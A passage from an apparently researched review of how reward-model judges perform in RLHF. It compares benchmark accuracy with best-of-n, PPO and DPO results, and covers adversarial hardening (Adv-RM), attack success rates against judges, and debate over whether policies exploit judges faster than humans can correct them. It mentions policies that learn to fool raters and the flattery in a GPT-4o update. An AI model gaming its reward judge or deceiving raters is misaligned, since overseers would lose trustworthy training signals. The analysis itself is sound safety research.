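Bukharin's group found no such loss. The hardened judge scored 84.0% on RewardBench and the ordinary judge 83.3%. The hardened judge did better on difficult conversations (64.0% against 61.2%) and reasoning (90.7% against 89.4%), and slightly worse on easy conversations (96.1% against 97.2%) and safety (85.1% against 85.4%). The overall gain of 0.7 points is about the size of the sampling error on a test with 2,985 prompts, so it is weak evidence of an improvement but good evidence against a large loss.

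The comparison is not fully independent, because the group used RewardBench scores to decide which version of each judge to keep. An overall score could also fail to reveal new errors among the highest-scored answers, and those answers matter most for best-of-n.

One explanation for the difference from image classifiers is that Adv-RM trains the judge for a much weaker kind of robustness. An image defence usually tries to keep the classifier's output constant throughout a ball around every training image, so the classifier has to ignore fine details that help it with ordinary images. Adv-RM only adds some bad answers to the training data and labels them as bad. This doesn't require the judge to ignore useful information, so its performance on ordinary inputs need not suffer. Adding too many examples did cause harm, although the harm appeared in the trained policies.

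*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also cites evidence that an image classifier hardened against one type of attack can become weaker against another. Bukharin's group tested its hardened judges only against Adv-RM, so it's unknown whether judges have the same problem.

### Accuracy predicts selection better than training

Preserving a judge's accuracy is valuable only if accuracy leads to better outputs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardBench 2* for best-of-n and PPO, using Tulu 3 8B SFT as the base policy for both. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six subject areas, the judge has to give the highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The sixth has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow,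 and tests whether the judge scores all of them above the wrong answers without strongly favouring one correct answer.

In a best-of-n experiment, each of 113 judges chose among 16 answers to every question in seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following. The judges' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they chose. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar pattern with an older base policy, where judges that scored higher on its benchmark brought larger best-of-n gains in programming and mathematics.

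The 0.87 figure depends partly on the base policy. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models but found that too many of the models' 16 answers were correct, which left the judges little to distinguish. Benchmark scores may therefore predict best-of-n results less well for a developer with a strong model.

For PPO, the policy was trained against 17 judges with a KL penalty, and the best checkpoint was taken from each set of runs. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

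| Judges | Number | Benchmark score | Average score, best-of-16 | Average score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the policy, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| As above, but deliberately weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a different fine-tuned model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Related to the policy, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

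The three judges in the third row had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results under best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy under PPO. The judge with the top benchmark score raised the average from 54.1 to only 54.5, while a judge that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised it to 60.2.

The published scores give the following correlations with the benchmark.

| Judges included | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
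|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| The 14 that aren't deliberately weak | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| The 9 that match the policy | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The positive correlation with PPO comes entirely from the three weak judges. A benchmark can therefore identify a judge too poor to train with, but in this experiment it couldn't rank the others. The correlation of −0.26 with PPO among the nine matching judges means little, because their PPO results all lie within 1.2 points of one another. Their correlation with best-of-16 is also unreliable, since it falls from 0.71 to about 0.35 without the lowest-scoring judge.

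Best-of-n results don't predict training results any better. Among the 14 judges that weren't deliberately weak, the correlation between the best-of-16 and PPO results is about −0.54. The negative sign comes from the mismatched judges, but a developer who chose a judge by its best-of-16 results would have picked the one that did worst under PPO.

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor PPO results to the mismatch between judge and policy. These three judges came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy belongs to the Tulu family. Both share a base model but had different later training. The gap remained when they repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty. Other accuracy benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, showed the same split between selection and training.

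The experiment doesn't establish why a mismatch should matter for PPO but not for best-of-n. One difference is that best-of-n uses the judge to rank answers from a fixed policy, whereas PPO keeps changing the answers that the judge scores. Another is that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while PPO also uses their size. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reinforcement learning is affected by the spread of a judge's scores over a policy's answers, as well as by the judge's accuracy.

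The nearly identical results for the nine matching judges may also reflect the team's choice to score each run by its best checkpoint. That measure leaves out any later decline, which the KL penalty probably delays. Adv-RM had little effect on the best result but a large effect on how long training could continue. If the nine judges differed in robustness in the same way, these scores wouldn't show it.

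Malik and colleagues consider the benchmark a reasonable guide to choosing an existing judge for best-of-n. For PPO, they recommend using a high-scoring judge's training recipe on a model related to one's own policy.

### Training on selected answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a stronger link between accuracy and training. The paper introduced PPE, which includes the pools of 32 answers per prompt that *Whether or Where?* later reused. PPE also contains 16,038 pairs of answers, each with the choice made by a user of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models.

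To see which measurements predict the results of training, the team had nine leading judges each score 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the judge's top-scored answer became the preferred one, and a lower-ranked answer became the rejected one. The team then used DPO to train a separate copy of the model on each judge's choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models with one another and with three models that had not had this training.

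The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. On the usual scale, the top model would beat the bottom one about 56% of the time. The untrained model was rated 1178, and four of the nine judges produced models rated slightly lower, though these differences are within the margin of error. One of the four was Nemotron-4, the 340-billion-parameter judge that Bukharin's group later attacked.

A judge's accuracy on the human-preference pairs best predicted the rating of the model trained with it, with a correlation of 0.77. Giving more weight to each judge's worst subject areas raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to be reliable in every area because training can exploit a weakness in any one of them.

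These correlations come from only nine judges, so a measured value of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of metric and subject area, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be an overestimate, much as the top-scored of many answers tends to be overrated.

Measures based on the judges' best-of-32 curves predicted the votes less well than pairwise accuracy did. Several judges' curves showed overoptimization on the programming questions, but Frick and colleagues learned little about the trained models from this. They note that such measures might matter more for training methods that are more prone to overoptimization.

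Frick and colleagues used DPO, which may explain why accuracy predicted more here than in the PPO experiment. The judge scored only answers from the original model, not those the policy wrote during training. This was close to best-of-16 selection, and DPO then trained the policy to imitate the choices. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may place different demands on a judge. The two studies also measured success differently, one by popular vote and the other mostly by tests with correct answers.

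Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, but all nine judges had high RewardBench scores, which makes any correlation among them unreliable. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the original RewardBench and the new one were less closely correlated for outside developers' judges than for judges they had trained themselves. Developers may therefore have tuned their judges to the older test, which would also weaken the evidence that Adv-RM preserved accuracy, since that evidence comes from the original RewardBench.

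### Do judges need to withstand every attack?

Researchers disagree about whether a judge's vulnerability to attack is a serious problem for training. In the FAR.AI post *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Adam Gleave argues that it is. Most plans for making advanced AI safe use helper models to train or check a main model. Gleave rates the risk that the main model will exploit its helper as high for reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, and as low to medium for a tool that only audits the finished model.

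Even an auditing tool can come under some optimization pressure, for example if developers use its results to decide which training runs to abandon. Picking the best of 20 runs by a judge's score is best-of-20 applied to whole models. The n-fold limit, which does not apply to reinforcement learning, means that a fault affecting one run in 1,000 would affect the chosen model at most 2% of the time.

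The post argues that more capable models probably won't become robust on their own. FAR.AI researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The post gives a 20% chance that robustness will be solved before AI transforms society and a 35% chance that it will never be solved. It therefore argues for safety methods that still work when their helper models have flaws.

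The opposing view is that ordinary training needs much less than this. If a policy finds an exploit, the exploit appears in the answers people rate next. Their ratings correct the judge, and training continues. The judge only has to be accurate about the answers the current policy writes, and a KL penalty keeps the policy from moving too far between corrections. A fragile judge makes training less efficient because people have to rate more answers, but quality declines gradually.

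The post agrees that fresh human feedback helps, but warns that a policy may exploit the judge faster than people can respond, or may learn to fool the people too. The disagreement is partly about how many ratings it takes to fix a flaw. The rating work stays manageable if one correction removes a whole family of exploits, but could become prohibitive if people have to correct almost every exploit separately.

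Adv-RM provides some evidence for both positions. Its success rates of 79–100% show that leading judges in 2025 were still easy to exploit. But two rounds of about 1,000 comparisons were enough to stop the attack, so each correction must have covered many similar answers. This supports the view that repairs take a manageable number of comparisons, at least for flaws as obvious as nonsense text. The result doesn't test human feedback directly, since a machine found and labelled the examples.

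The evidence for relying on a KL penalty is weaker. In the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, one judge chose the right answer far less often than random guessing would. The score of the policy trained against it fell from 54.1 to 38.0 despite the penalty. Gao and colleagues had already found that a penalty improved true quality no more than stopping early did. With a single judge, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty so strong that it also prevented much of the improvement.

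However, the nine matching judges produced almost equally good policies, even though the judges' benchmark scores differed by nearly 19 points. Moderate inaccuracy did little harm when the judge suited the policy and training stopped at the right time, which is consistent with graceful degradation.

Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO, which some who doubted the need for robust judges had hoped would avoid the problem.

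Human feedback can repair a judge only if people recognize the exploit. Most of the flaws that Adv-RM found are easy to see, but the flattery in the withdrawn GPT-4o update was harder for users to recognize as a fault.
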